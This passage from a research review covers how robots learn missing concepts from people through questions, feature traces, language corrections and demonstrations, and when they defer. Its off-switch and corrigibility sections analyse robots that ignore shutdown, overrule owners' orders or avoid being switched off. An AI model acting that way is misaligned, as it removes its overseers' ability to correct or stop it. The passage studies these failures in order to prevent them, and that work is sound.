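| Learns of new variables from advice and questions | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Knows all 21 variables from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The expert's advice and answers made up for most of what the agent lacked, but the agent still did worse than one that had every variable from the start.

*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) extends the idea to tasks with many steps. In one task, a robot has to buy coffee and bring it to its owner, and it gets wet if it rains and it has no umbrella. At first, the only action it knows is moving, and the only fact it tracks is whether the owner has coffee. It discovers the rest with the expert's help and learns to do the task optimally. Innes and Lascarides also prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent's average loss eventually falls to a level the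 expert will tolerate.

The expert's tolerance matters because the expert comments only when the agent is doing badly enough. With a very tolerant expert, the robot never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, since staying dry improved its reward only slightly. Real owners presumably tolerate small annoyances too, and a robot that relies on their complaints will never learn about those.

Both papers make the strong assumption that the expert never makes a mistake and communicates in a formal language. If a real owner gives contradictory advice, she may have changed her mind or been careless the first time, so the contradiction doesn't prove that a variable is missing. Innes and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe a variable once it has heard the variable's name, but a household robot that hears the word "laptop" still has to work out what to measure.

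### Teaching the feature by hand

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* presents a method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), for getting that measurement from a person who gives neither a name nor a number. FERL begins when the robot asks for a lesson because it has low confidence in its features.

The owner answers with feature traces. In each one, she guides the robot's hand away from the laptop until she is comfortable with the distance, and she varies the direction and height between traces. The traces demonstrate only this feature, not the whole task. A useful trace can be a terrible way to carry coffee, because it should start at the laptop, where the coffee least belongs.

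The robot assumes that the feature gets weaker all along the trace, so each position should have a higher value than every later one. In the experiments, a trace contained 31 positions on average, which gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces give 4,650. Asking the owner to rate positions directly would take far more effort for the same amount of data, and people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences.

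A small neural network then learns to give each position a value φ. For any pair, it predicts that position a has a higher value than position b with probability

P(a above b) = exp(φ(a)) / (exp(φ(a)) + exp(φ(b)))

Training adjusts the network to make the observed orderings likely. If the network gives the earlier position a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, the probability of the correct order is 73%. If it reverses the values, the probability is 27%.

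These pairs don't show how one trace compares with another, so a second part of the training encourages all the starting positions to share one value and all the end positions to share another. By default, the robot treats each trace as running from the feature's highest value to its lowest. Someone who wants to start halfway can specify this with a percentage.

Finally, the robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It works out how the push would have changed the whole path, then updates the weight. In terms of costs, the rule is

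new weight = old weight − α × (feature on corrected path − feature on original path)

where α sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the laptop feature from 4 to 1 and α = 0.1, the weight goes from 0 to 0.3, and the robot plans a new path that keeps further from the laptop. It changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which after a lesson is the new one. This helps to protect what it had already learned about length and tilt.

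### How good the taught features were

The researchers first taught six features on a real robot arm, using traces from someone who knew how the algorithm worked. The features were height above the table, tilt of the cup, horizontal distance from a laptop, the same distance with the laptop somewhere new, distance from a person (counting more in front of them than to the side), and avoidance of two objects and the gap between them. They checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions of the arm, many far from any trace.

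Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. With ten traces, most of the learned features closely resembled the true ones, but the network learned only the general shape of the feature for two objects and the gap between them. That feature needs more traces, some of them with percentages.

Then 12 people who were new to the method taught the table, laptop and person features, using ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a mouse, which several complained about. Their features were still much closer in quality to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. The difference between users and experts wasn't significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people this is weak evidence that they were equally good, and the researchers expected novices to do somewhat worse.

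A better feature is useful only if it leads to a better reward function. The researchers compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns the whole reward function from demonstrations. In the first set of tests, the robot had two features and lacked a third. Both methods could use the two it had, and the demonstrations contained about twice as many positions as FERL's traces. FERL's reward function was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested.

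This was still true when FERL used the novices' mouse-drawn traces and the rival method used an expert's demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert also supplied the corrections that set FERL's weights. One likely reason is that traces start in the space above the laptop, while good demonstrations avoid it and so contain little direct information about what is wrong with being there.

FERL did less well when the robot started with no features and people had to teach every one. With expert traces, it beat deep inverse reinforcement learning on rewards that combined two or three features, but the two methods behaved equally well on a single simple feature. With novices' traces, FERL had no reliable advantage. The researchers attributed this partly to the mouse and partly to the rival method's better data, which is plausible, but they couldn't test it at the time. A robot that mostly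 works and lacks one concept is in the earlier situation, where even imperfect traces helped.

### Putting the feature into words

An owner who can say "keep it away from my laptop" may wonder why she has to move the robot's arm ten times. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, from October 2026, argues that language is better than movement for teaching a robot which features matter, because people can usually describe the features they care about. A complaint can convey both what to avoid and why, so demonstrations only need to set the weights.

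ALGAE, Peng and colleagues' 2024 method, used a language model to add features. The newer method, FLEX, makes three kinds of edit in a fixed order, starting with adding a feature if the complaint calls for one. The language model names the feature and then writes a short program to compute it, for example from the positions of the hand and the laptop. If the robot can already locate the objects, this program provides a way to get from a name to a measurement, a step that Innes and colleagues assumed.

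Next, the model infers the intention behind the complaint and generalizes features that are too narrow, so "distance to laptop" may become "distance to electronics". Finally, it goes through the list one feature at a time and masks, or removes, those the task doesn't need.

The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE and two other methods, one that starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones, and one that asks the language model for a complete new list in a single step. In each test, a simulated robot crossed a small grid after receiving a correction such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

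| What the feature list needed | ALGAE | Remove from long list | New list in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

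The researchers built these scenarios from FLEX's own three operations, so it isn't surprising that a method with all three scored highest. The comparison with the one-step method is more informative, because that method was free to make any edit and still scored only 0.64 on the simplest case. Breaking the job into small questions made GPT-4o much more reliable. When the researchers tested the operations separately, generalizing failed in 5.7% of trials and masking in 3.8%.

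Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm that was carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding what they wanted and leaving other behaviour alone. Between FLEX and the method that prunes a long list, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. No difference in ease of use was significant. The researchers also combined these typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX had learned the right reward by the end of each series of five corrections.

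FLEX doesn't decide when to ask. In these tests, people watched the robot go wrong and then typed what was wrong. FLEX also ignores any information about degree in a complaint. From "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot learns that laptops matter, but it has to learn how much they matter from demonstrations.

### When people can't isolate the feature

The approach depends on people knowing what is missing and separating it from everything else. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* acknowledges that someone who wants the robot to move "comfortably" may have no idea how to teach that. In more ordinary cases, it argues, the person has just pushed the arm, so she presumably knows what she was trying to correct. That seems fair when the problem is coffee held over a laptop. But people can know that a movement looks wrong without knowing why, and in the user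 study described earlier, participants often picked the wrong feature after watching a robot's planned movement.

The user studies of FERL and FLEX don't settle this, because the researchers told participants what to teach. FERL's participants saw a three-dimensional picture of each feature before they taught it. FLEX's participants corrected the robot to match a preference that the researchers had chosen, with the ideal path on the screen for comparison. Both studies show that people can teach a feature once they have it clearly in mind, but neither tests whether people can work out what is bothering them in the first place.

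Supporters of asking can reply that a trace doesn't require a name, so it can work for features that are easy to point to but hard to describe. A person may also find it easier to respond to examples than to an open question. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, 59% of the feature queries came with a gesture or an action, such as holding a block in several ways while asking whether the grip mattered. For something like comfort, the robot might do better to vary its speed and its distance from the person and see which of them she reacts to. This only works for features the robot can already vary on purpose, and nobody in these studies tried it.

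Traces can also teach the wrong feature. If the owner always moves the arm from the laptop towards the window, the network may learn to measure distance from the window. Varying the direction of the traces helps, and so does moving the laptop between traces, as the researchers did to teach the feature that had to work with the laptop in a new place.

A harder problem was that many of the robot's own measurements change together as the arm moves, and the network often relied on the wrong ones. To get good results, the researchers trained each feature on positions alone or on orientations alone. In effect, this told the robot what sort of feature to expect, and an owner at home would have to do the same. The researchers suggest that the robot could instead train several networks and ask for new traces where the networks disagree, but they haven't tested this.

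A feature described in words avoids the confusion with the window, since a program that computes distance to the laptop doesn't use the window's position. The feature can still be too narrow without anyone noticing. In one of FLEX's test sequences, the user is satisfied as long as a phone lies right by the laptop, and the problem shows up only in the next round, when the laptop is gone.

We also don't know how well these methods work for the general public. All 12 of FERL's participants had a technical background, and 11 were men. Basu and colleagues recruited ten students. FLEX provides some evidence, since five of its 12 participants had little or no experience with robots and typing a complaint takes no special skill. But with so few people, we can't tell how often an ordinary owner would give an answer that leads the robot to a wrong feature.

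Wrong answers matter because FERL adds whatever feature it has learned, good or bad. The researchers suggest two checks. The robot could recalculate its confidence with the new feature included, and reject the feature if it still doesn't explain what the owner did. Or it could show her how it would now behave and let her decide whether to keep the feature. The second check seems more reliable, since a feature can explain one push and still be wrong, but it takes more of her time.

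## The case for asking to be shown

An owner who can't say what bothers her about the way her robot carries coffee can often still take hold of its arm and move it the way she likes. Her movement will include details that nobody thought to mention, such as slowing down near the edge of the table. When the robot asks to be shown, she doesn't have to explain what matters, because the robot has to work that out from her demonstration.

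A lot of human skill is hard to put into words. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* (Miton and DeDeo, 2022) begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Teachers often guide the learner's body instead of explaining, for example by tying a beginner's wrist to a fishing rod. In the paper's mathematical model, a teacher who fixes only about 10% of what a learner does can pass on a whole practice, because the learner finds the rest through feedback. For example, a rider whose back is in the wrong position finds everything else harder. But a robot that carries coffee over a laptop gets no feedback until it spills some.

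Miton and DeDeo also give the main reason to doubt that showing is enough. A learner has to know which parts of a performance matter, and that knowledge is often tacit too. They note that a beginner can't learn the violin by watching an orchestra.

### When the teacher doesn't know what the learner perceives

To explain what she wants, the owner needs some idea of what the robot can already represent, and she usually has none. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested how much this matters with 164 pairs of people playing a game. The learner had eight seconds per round to collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points, and saw colours and shapes that indicated the values. The teacher saw the values themselves. Some teachers also saw the colours and shapes, while others didn't. After each round, the teacher either typed messages or played the same level while the learner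 watched. These were the learners' average final scores:

| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the colours and shapes barely helped. Those teachers tended to write about positions or individual objects, such as "top left corner is the best". Demonstrations worked about equally well whether or not the teacher could see the colours and shapes.

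This is good evidence that showing helps when the teacher doesn't know what the learner perceives. But all the learners could see the colours and shapes they needed to make sense of a demonstration. A robot that measures only length and tilt lacks the information it would need. Asking to be shown can give it the missing concept only if it learns from something richer than those two measurements.

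### Learning a reward without a feature list

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. One widely used version, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, can work on raw observations, such as the positions of all the objects on a table.

Many patterns of behaviour would match a person's demonstrations on average. The method chooses the pattern with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so that it assumes as little as possible beyond what the person did. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that the result has an exponential form:

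P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Here R is the total reward along a path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the noisily rational model again, with β fixed at 1 and reward in place of cost. The robot learns by adjusting R until the demonstrated paths are as probable as possible.

If R is a weighted sum of features, each adjustment follows a simple rule:

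change in weight ∝ average feature value in the demonstrations − average value the current reward predicts

Suppose the owner's paths stay 40 centimetres from the laptop on average, while the robot's current reward predicts 20. The weight on distance then rises until the two averages match.

That rule still needs a distance feature. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that gives every state its own reward. Training raises the reward of states the person visits more often than the current reward predicts and lowers the reward of states she visits less often. If the robot expects the cup to pass over the keyboard and the owner never takes it there, the reward for that path falls, even though nobody has defined a laptop feature.

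Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on simplified benchmark problems, with simulated demonstrators that chose 30% of their actions at random. A robot arm has too many possible paths to add up, so in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the robot samples paths that score well under its current reward and compares the demonstrations with those.

### Why a few demonstrations fit many rewards

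Suppose the owner carries a cup across the table three times. She keeps it upright every time, but passes 10, 25 and 45 centimetres from the laptop. All three paths also happen to curve to the left.

From these paths, the robot could conclude that she likes upright cups, that she likes curving left, or both. These explanations make the same predictions until someone rearranges the table. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the problem inherently ill-posed, because infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour. More varied demonstrations would rule many of them out, but people can't give many. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), one earlier method needed over 200 hours of demonstrations for tasks like folding a T-shirt. This is also why teaching a feature separately with traces usually worked better than learning the whole reward from demonstrations.

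The varying distances cause a different problem, which remains even if the robot has a laptop feature. Suppose the three paths are the only ones available. If the owner doesn't care about the laptop, she picks each path with a probability of one third, so her three choices together have a probability of 3.7%. If she values distance, with a reward of 1 for every 10 centimetres, she picks the three paths with probabilities of 2.6%, 11.6% and 85.8%, so her three choices together have a probability of 0.26%. Her choices therefore favour indifference by about 14 to 1.

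But she may care about the distance even though she neglected it. Three more demonstrations like these would raise the odds to about 200 to 1, making the robot surer of a conclusion that may be false. Peng and colleagues also observed that people often struggle to convey everything they want in a few demonstrations.

### Asking for demonstrations of a neglected feature

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu, the robot directs the person's attention by naming the feature. For example, once it has identified distance to the laptop from the variation between demonstrations, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle this distance and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

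The robot also has to combine the new demonstrations with the old ones sensibly. Suppose the owner now passes the laptop at 45 centimetres three times. If the robot pools all six paths, the odds that she cares about distance are only 1.2 to 1, because the first three, careless paths nearly cancel the careful ones. If it treats those first three as uninformative about the laptop, the odds are 17 to 1.

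Merker, Walker and Bobu get this effect by using different values of β for the two sets of demonstrations. In the original set, the neglected feature gets a low β and the others get a high one. They swap these values for the new set, since someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt. They chose the high and low values using simulated people.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. It learned better when it asked about the features it had flagged than when it asked about random ones, and it did nearly as well as a robot that knew exactly what the person had neglected. This held even when the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as a fork and an apple.

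### The study with a real arm

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without guidance, after performing the path it rated best, or after naming the neglected feature. Each person tried all three ways, each time giving three demonstrations for a robot that had learned too little about distance to people and three for one that had learned too little about distance to a laptop.

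The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the robot's choices improved or worsened, on a scale where a change of 1 spans the full range from worst to best.

| How the robot asked | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| After performing its own path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
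| After naming the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The improvement from naming the feature was significantly greater than the change in either of the other conditions (p < 0.001), but it was only about 2% of the scale. The comparison also favoured the explanations, because the robot used the special weighting only after it had named a feature and so had a reason to assume what the person was concentrating on. When the researchers weighted the demonstrations in all three conditions that way, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). When they used ordinary pooling instead, even the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017.

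So most of the benefit seems to have come from the robot interpreting the demonstrations better, rather than from people giving better ones. That is still a reason to name the feature, since otherwise the robot would have to guess what its teacher had in mind. But the result is weaker evidence that explanations make people better teachers.

The explanations changed how people approached the tasks. After an explanation, participants reported emphasising the named feature in 23 of 24 tasks, whereas after watching the robot's path they emphasised only other features in 9 of 24. Explanations also led them to control the unnamed features less tightly. But participants' average distance from the laptop was nearly the same in all conditions, and it varied more from person to person after an explanation. Some thought they should show a safe working distance, which could be quite close, while others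 kept the mug as far away as they could. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour and having the robot ask whether the feature matters at all before it requests demonstrations.

Explanations did not significantly reduce workload, and people showed no significant preference for them. People had to guide the same arm through the same movement whatever the robot said beforehand. Among those who preferred to watch the robot's path first, some said that seeing it gave them something concrete to fix.

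### What the robot can ask when it has no name for the feature

The study tested a related problem rather than a missing concept, because distance to the laptop was already on the robot's list of features. A robot without that feature can't name it in a question. It can only ask for a demonstration without guidance, or perform its planned path and ask the owner to do better. In the study, both requests led to slightly worse rewards.

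That comparison may underestimate how well asking works for a robot that has just been pushed, because its owner has just seen something she dislikes, while the participants in the study had to guess what was wrong. But it suggests that saying only "show me" isn't enough to get people to demonstrate the right thing.

Telling people that they are teaching can help. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else. In the second experiment, 58 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and sometimes looped back and forth between two safe colours.

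A standard inverse reinforcement learning method recovered the true rewards better from the showing paths, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts at the task. This supports asking the owner for a demonstration rather than just watching them make coffee. It also means the robot shouldn't copy everything it sees, since a loop that helps to teach the task would waste time when the robot delivers a cup.

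People don't always adapt in this way. Most of the demonstrators in Sumers and colleagues' game played for the highest score, although their own points didn't count. The eight-second limit may have left them little time for anything else. Ho and colleagues' participants also knew exactly which colours were safe and that their partner had to learn this, so they could choose demonstrations that taught it. An owner who doesn't know that her robot can't represent laptops doesn't know what her demonstrations need to teach. When the robot asks, it could at least tell her which push it failed to understand.

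### What large robot models add

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, use knowledge from many earlier tasks to interpret a new demonstration. *See Once, Then Act* (2025) describes one that can infer an unfamiliar task from a single video. Its success on unfamiliar tasks dropped sharply when the researchers removed the video and left only a written instruction, but it could still infer the goal from the video alone. For these tasks, the video provided information that was missing from the instruction.

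*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) deals with recognising how someone wants a familiar task done, which is a different problem from recognising a new task. Its model first learns from tasks with labelled preferences, then identifies the same preferences in unlabelled demonstrations of a new task. This saves people from labelling preferences again for each new task, but users can select only from the preferences the model learned at the start. If none of the original tasks involved keeping liquids away from electronics, users have no command for it.

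*TacStyle* (2026) needs fewer labels for tasks that depend on touch. A user might label only the gentlest and the most forceful styles, and the robot can produce the styles in between. This suits someone who can't say how much pressure feels right, but it assumes that the user and the robot already agree that gentleness is what should vary.

Large models make it easier to learn from one or two demonstrations, mostly by narrowing down what the person could mean. They help less when the person's preference is unlike anything in their training, which is when a missing concept is hardest to learn.

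### When showing beats telling

Showing helps most when the owner can't name what she wants or doesn't know what the robot perceives. It has much less of an advantage over telling when both can see and name the same things. Under those conditions in Sumers and colleagues' game, demonstrations scored no better than messages and taught a vaguer concept. Learners who watched demonstrations were more likely to realise that circles were good, but only learners whose teachers could describe the colours found out how much more the best colour of circle was worth.

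*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. Its robot represents a scene as 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, a laptop and a person. From an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", a language model picks out the numbers that matter. Training then penalises the reward function if changing any of the other numbers changes the reward. This discourages the robot from concluding that the owner likes curving left. In simulation, the method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that took the instruction as an input but didn't use it to rule out any of the numbers.

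A demonstration can also clarify a vague instruction. If the owner says only "Stay away", a language model compares the path she demonstrates with the shortest one and infers what she was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Hwang and colleagues also scored how well the system picked out the relevant numbers, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.67 with vague instructions alone, 0.78 when it used demonstrations to clarify them, and 0.88 with clear instructions. Demonstrations therefore closed about half the gap between vague and clear instructions. The test was fairly easy, though, because the person could only have meant the table, the laptop or the human, and the robot had the positions of all three.

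For coffee and a laptop, telling is better because the owner can name the problem in a second, while even a good demonstration leaves the robot to guess which of many differences mattered. But she may have no useful words for something like a comfortable way of handing over a cup. Showing is better in that case, as long as the robot's observations capture whatever makes the movement comfortable. Across her demonstrations, she should vary everything she doesn't care about, such as where the cup starts and which side the robot approaches from, so that fewer wrong explanations fit what the robot sees.

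Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations and then using words for specific corrections. The owner's push already gave the robot a partial demonstration, because it showed roughly where she wanted the cup to go. The robot should probably first ask her why she pushed it, and request a full demonstration if she can't explain.

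## The case for handing the decision back

Asking and being shown both require the robot to learn something new before it can carry on. It could instead leave the choice to its owner. She can say "not that way" without naming the laptop, and the robot can obey without working out what she meant.

### Ways of deferring

Deferral covers several kinds of behaviour. The robot can stop, which may leave it frozen with the cup in mid-air. It can abstain from the one judgement it can't make and keep doing the rest, such as holding the cup level while it waits to hear which route to take. It can hand over the task, so that the owner carries the coffee herself. Or it can follow her literal instruction even when its own calculation favours something else. The robot can stop without her help at first, but the other three options require her to be there. Following her instruction also requires the instruction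 to be good.

The robot considers only path length and tilt. It gives the laptop no weight, so it will put the laptop at risk to save a millimetre of travel. A robot that gave the laptop too little weight would still avoid it whenever the detour was short enough. The owner can weigh the laptop against the longer route, so the robot should leave the decision to her.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalizes a version of this argument mathematically. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain how much a particular action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

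Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| Robot's move | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Wait for her verdict | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person allows the action when it's good and blocks it when it's bad. This holds even when the robot is fairly confident that the action is good. If the action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, acting is worth 8.5 on average and waiting is worth 9.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

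Her verdict doesn't have to be perfect, either. If it is right with probability p, waiting in the first example is worth 14p − 8, so the robot should wait for anyone who is right more than 57% of the time.

Now suppose the action is carrying coffee across a desk, and the −20 is the damage when a laptop is in the way. A robot that can't represent this harm is certain that the action is worth +10. If the owner's judgment is perfect, waiting for it is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that she will stop it by mistake, waiting is worth only 9.9 and it prefers to act. For the owner, the action is still worth −2 on average, and letting her decide would still raise that to 6.

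Uncertainty about the features the robot does have may not help. It may be uncertain how much she values speed, and so estimate that the delivery is worth anywhere from 5 to 15. But every value in that range is positive, so it still has no reason to let her stop it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for the case where the robot's belief follows a normal distribution:

gain from waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

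- σ² is the variance of the robot's belief about the action's value, and μ is its mean.
- r is how much the person's probability of allowing the action rises, on average, for each extra unit of value.
- c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess.

When the robot is certain, σ² is zero and the gain can't be positive. Designers could make the robot less certain on purpose, but in the paper's simulations, it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Forcing it to defer lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

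An AI that lacks the concept behind a person's choices also sees less reason to wait for her decision. The robot that mistook its owner's five detours for near-random choices would defer to her less in the off-switch game, even though this is when it most needs her judgment.

In later work on the game, the robot's choice still depends on what it believes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out that choice for any belief and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people make errors, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. This paper leaves open how the results depend on the robot's initial beliefs, which are the problem when the robot lacks a concept.

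### When obedience beats judgement

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what a person wants from her orders, then does what it thinks is best. If the second robot has the right model and reasons optimally, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the person sometimes gives poor orders.

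The researchers then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features. The simulated person cared about ten features and chose among ten options each time. Robots whose lists included extra, irrelevant features still did better than robots that always obeyed, and they followed more orders than robots with the right list. Robots whose lists were missing features followed fewer orders than they should have, and they sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed.

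A robot that infers weights will perform an action only if some set of weights makes that action the best. No positive weights on length and tilt make the detour the best action, so the robot will overrule its owner no matter how often she orders the detour.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot is missing features. The robot first obeys every order for a while (ten orders in their simulation). For each order, it finds the weights that make that order most probable and checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. If it often would have chosen a different action, it is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

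Like situational confidence, the test gets weaker as the hypothesis space grows. With ten randomly generated options and nine features, each option is the best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacks one of the ten features would pass every time. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, which seems right if the extra features include the one that matters.

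Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another way the test can fail. A person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot represents both as a single action and always performs the worse one. Because both actions look the same to the robot, it concludes that it predicts her perfectly and keeps performing the worse one.

This could easily happen with the coffee. The detour and the curved path over the laptop have the same length and tilt. If the owner asks for a path like the one she just showed, the robot could carry the coffee over the keyboard and register the instruction as followed. Following an instruction literally works only if the robot can distinguish what she asked for from the alternatives. Replaying the exact positions she guided its arm through would be safer.

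### A stop command that doesn't depend on the robot's goals

Carey mainly argues that a shutdown command should work even when the robot's goals are wrong. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. But there's a 10% chance that a programming error makes the robot value the risky action at either 2 or 54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she says, since both values are higher than 1. In 5% of all cases she therefore loses 50. That averages to a loss of 2.5 across all cases, which outweighs anything she can gain in the others.

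An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the person can order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it does something else. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

Carey's robot has a sign error rather than a missing feature, but his result applies to both cases because either flaw leaves the robot sure of a wrong value. He also shows that hard-coding a robot to obey a shutdown command isn't enough if it can avoid situations in which anyone can give the command. Rewarding it for shutting down makes even a working robot switch itself off. Compensation for what it would lose by shutting down doesn't work if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that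 people can verify, in a robot with no incentive to remove it. He thinks this design is feasible but doesn't build it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) addresses incentives by giving the system a separate reward for keeping its off switch working. This could help a robot with a missing concept, since the reward doesn't depend on understanding laptops. But the paper proves that accepting correction and being useful are logically independent. A robot could stop every time its owner told it to and still plan the same path over the keyboard the next day. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's result as a limit on how far uncertainty alone can make a system defer.

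### Learning when to say "I don't know"

A stop command relies on the owner noticing the danger in time. A robot that recognized the limits of its knowledge could abstain before she had to intervene.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a type of learner that can either answer a question or say "I don't know". With high probability, all its answers must be accurate, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times. The simplest version keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. If they all give the same answer to a new question, it gives that answer. If they disagree, it says "I don't know", receives the right answer and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. Starting with 100 hypotheses, it needs to say "I don't know" at most 99 times.

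The guarantee of accuracy assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses. Suppose the coffee robot assumes that cost equals w times length, but doesn't know w. On its first delivery, across an empty table, it says "I don't know", and its owner tells it that a path of length 1.0 costs 1.0. Only w = 1 fits, so the robot will never say "I don't know" again. The next day there's a laptop in the way, and the robot predicts a cost of 1.0 for a path of the same length that actually costs 3.0. In this framework the learner is told the right answer only when it says "I don't know", so nothing corrects the mistake.

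As long as it is still asking questions, a robot with more hypotheses has a better chance of finding out that the truth lies outside them. It finds this out when an answer contradicts all its remaining hypotheses. But once those hypotheses agree on a wrong answer, the robot stops asking.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner that can consult a mentor when a mistake might be irreparable. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. For example, a delivery robot with a 0.1% chance of ruining something irreplaceable on each delivery would have only a 37% chance of completing a thousand deliveries without doing so. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

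They also prove that a learner can avoid catastrophe almost as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. This result requires a known, learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's, and it requires that the mentor's action in one situation be nearly as good in similar ones. A missing concept can break the second condition. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach with a learner that acts alone in situations close to those it has asked about and otherwise asks for help. If the coffee robot judged similarity only by length and tilt, it would treat a desk with a laptop the same as an empty one and wouldn't ask.

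### Putting "none of these" on the list

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that can hand back a decision when no option on its list seems right. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers calibrate these probabilities with a method called conformal prediction. They collect about 400 practice scenarios with known answers and check the probability the model gave each right answer. Suppose they want the robot to succeed 85% of the time, and the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 85% of the practice scenarios. The cutoff is then 0.2, apart from a small correction for sample size, and the robot keeps every option at or above it. It goes ahead if only one option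 remains and asks a person to choose if several do.

Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If both options pass the threshold, the robot asks which one to use. In tests in an office kitchen, the robot chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, it chose an acceptable plan 62% of the time.

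When none of the four proposed steps is right, the result depends on which options pass the threshold:

| Options that remain | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Not listed" and at least one other | The robot asks, and the person supplies the missing action |
| Several wrong options, without "not listed" | The robot asks, and the person halts it |
| One wrong option | The robot carries it out without asking |

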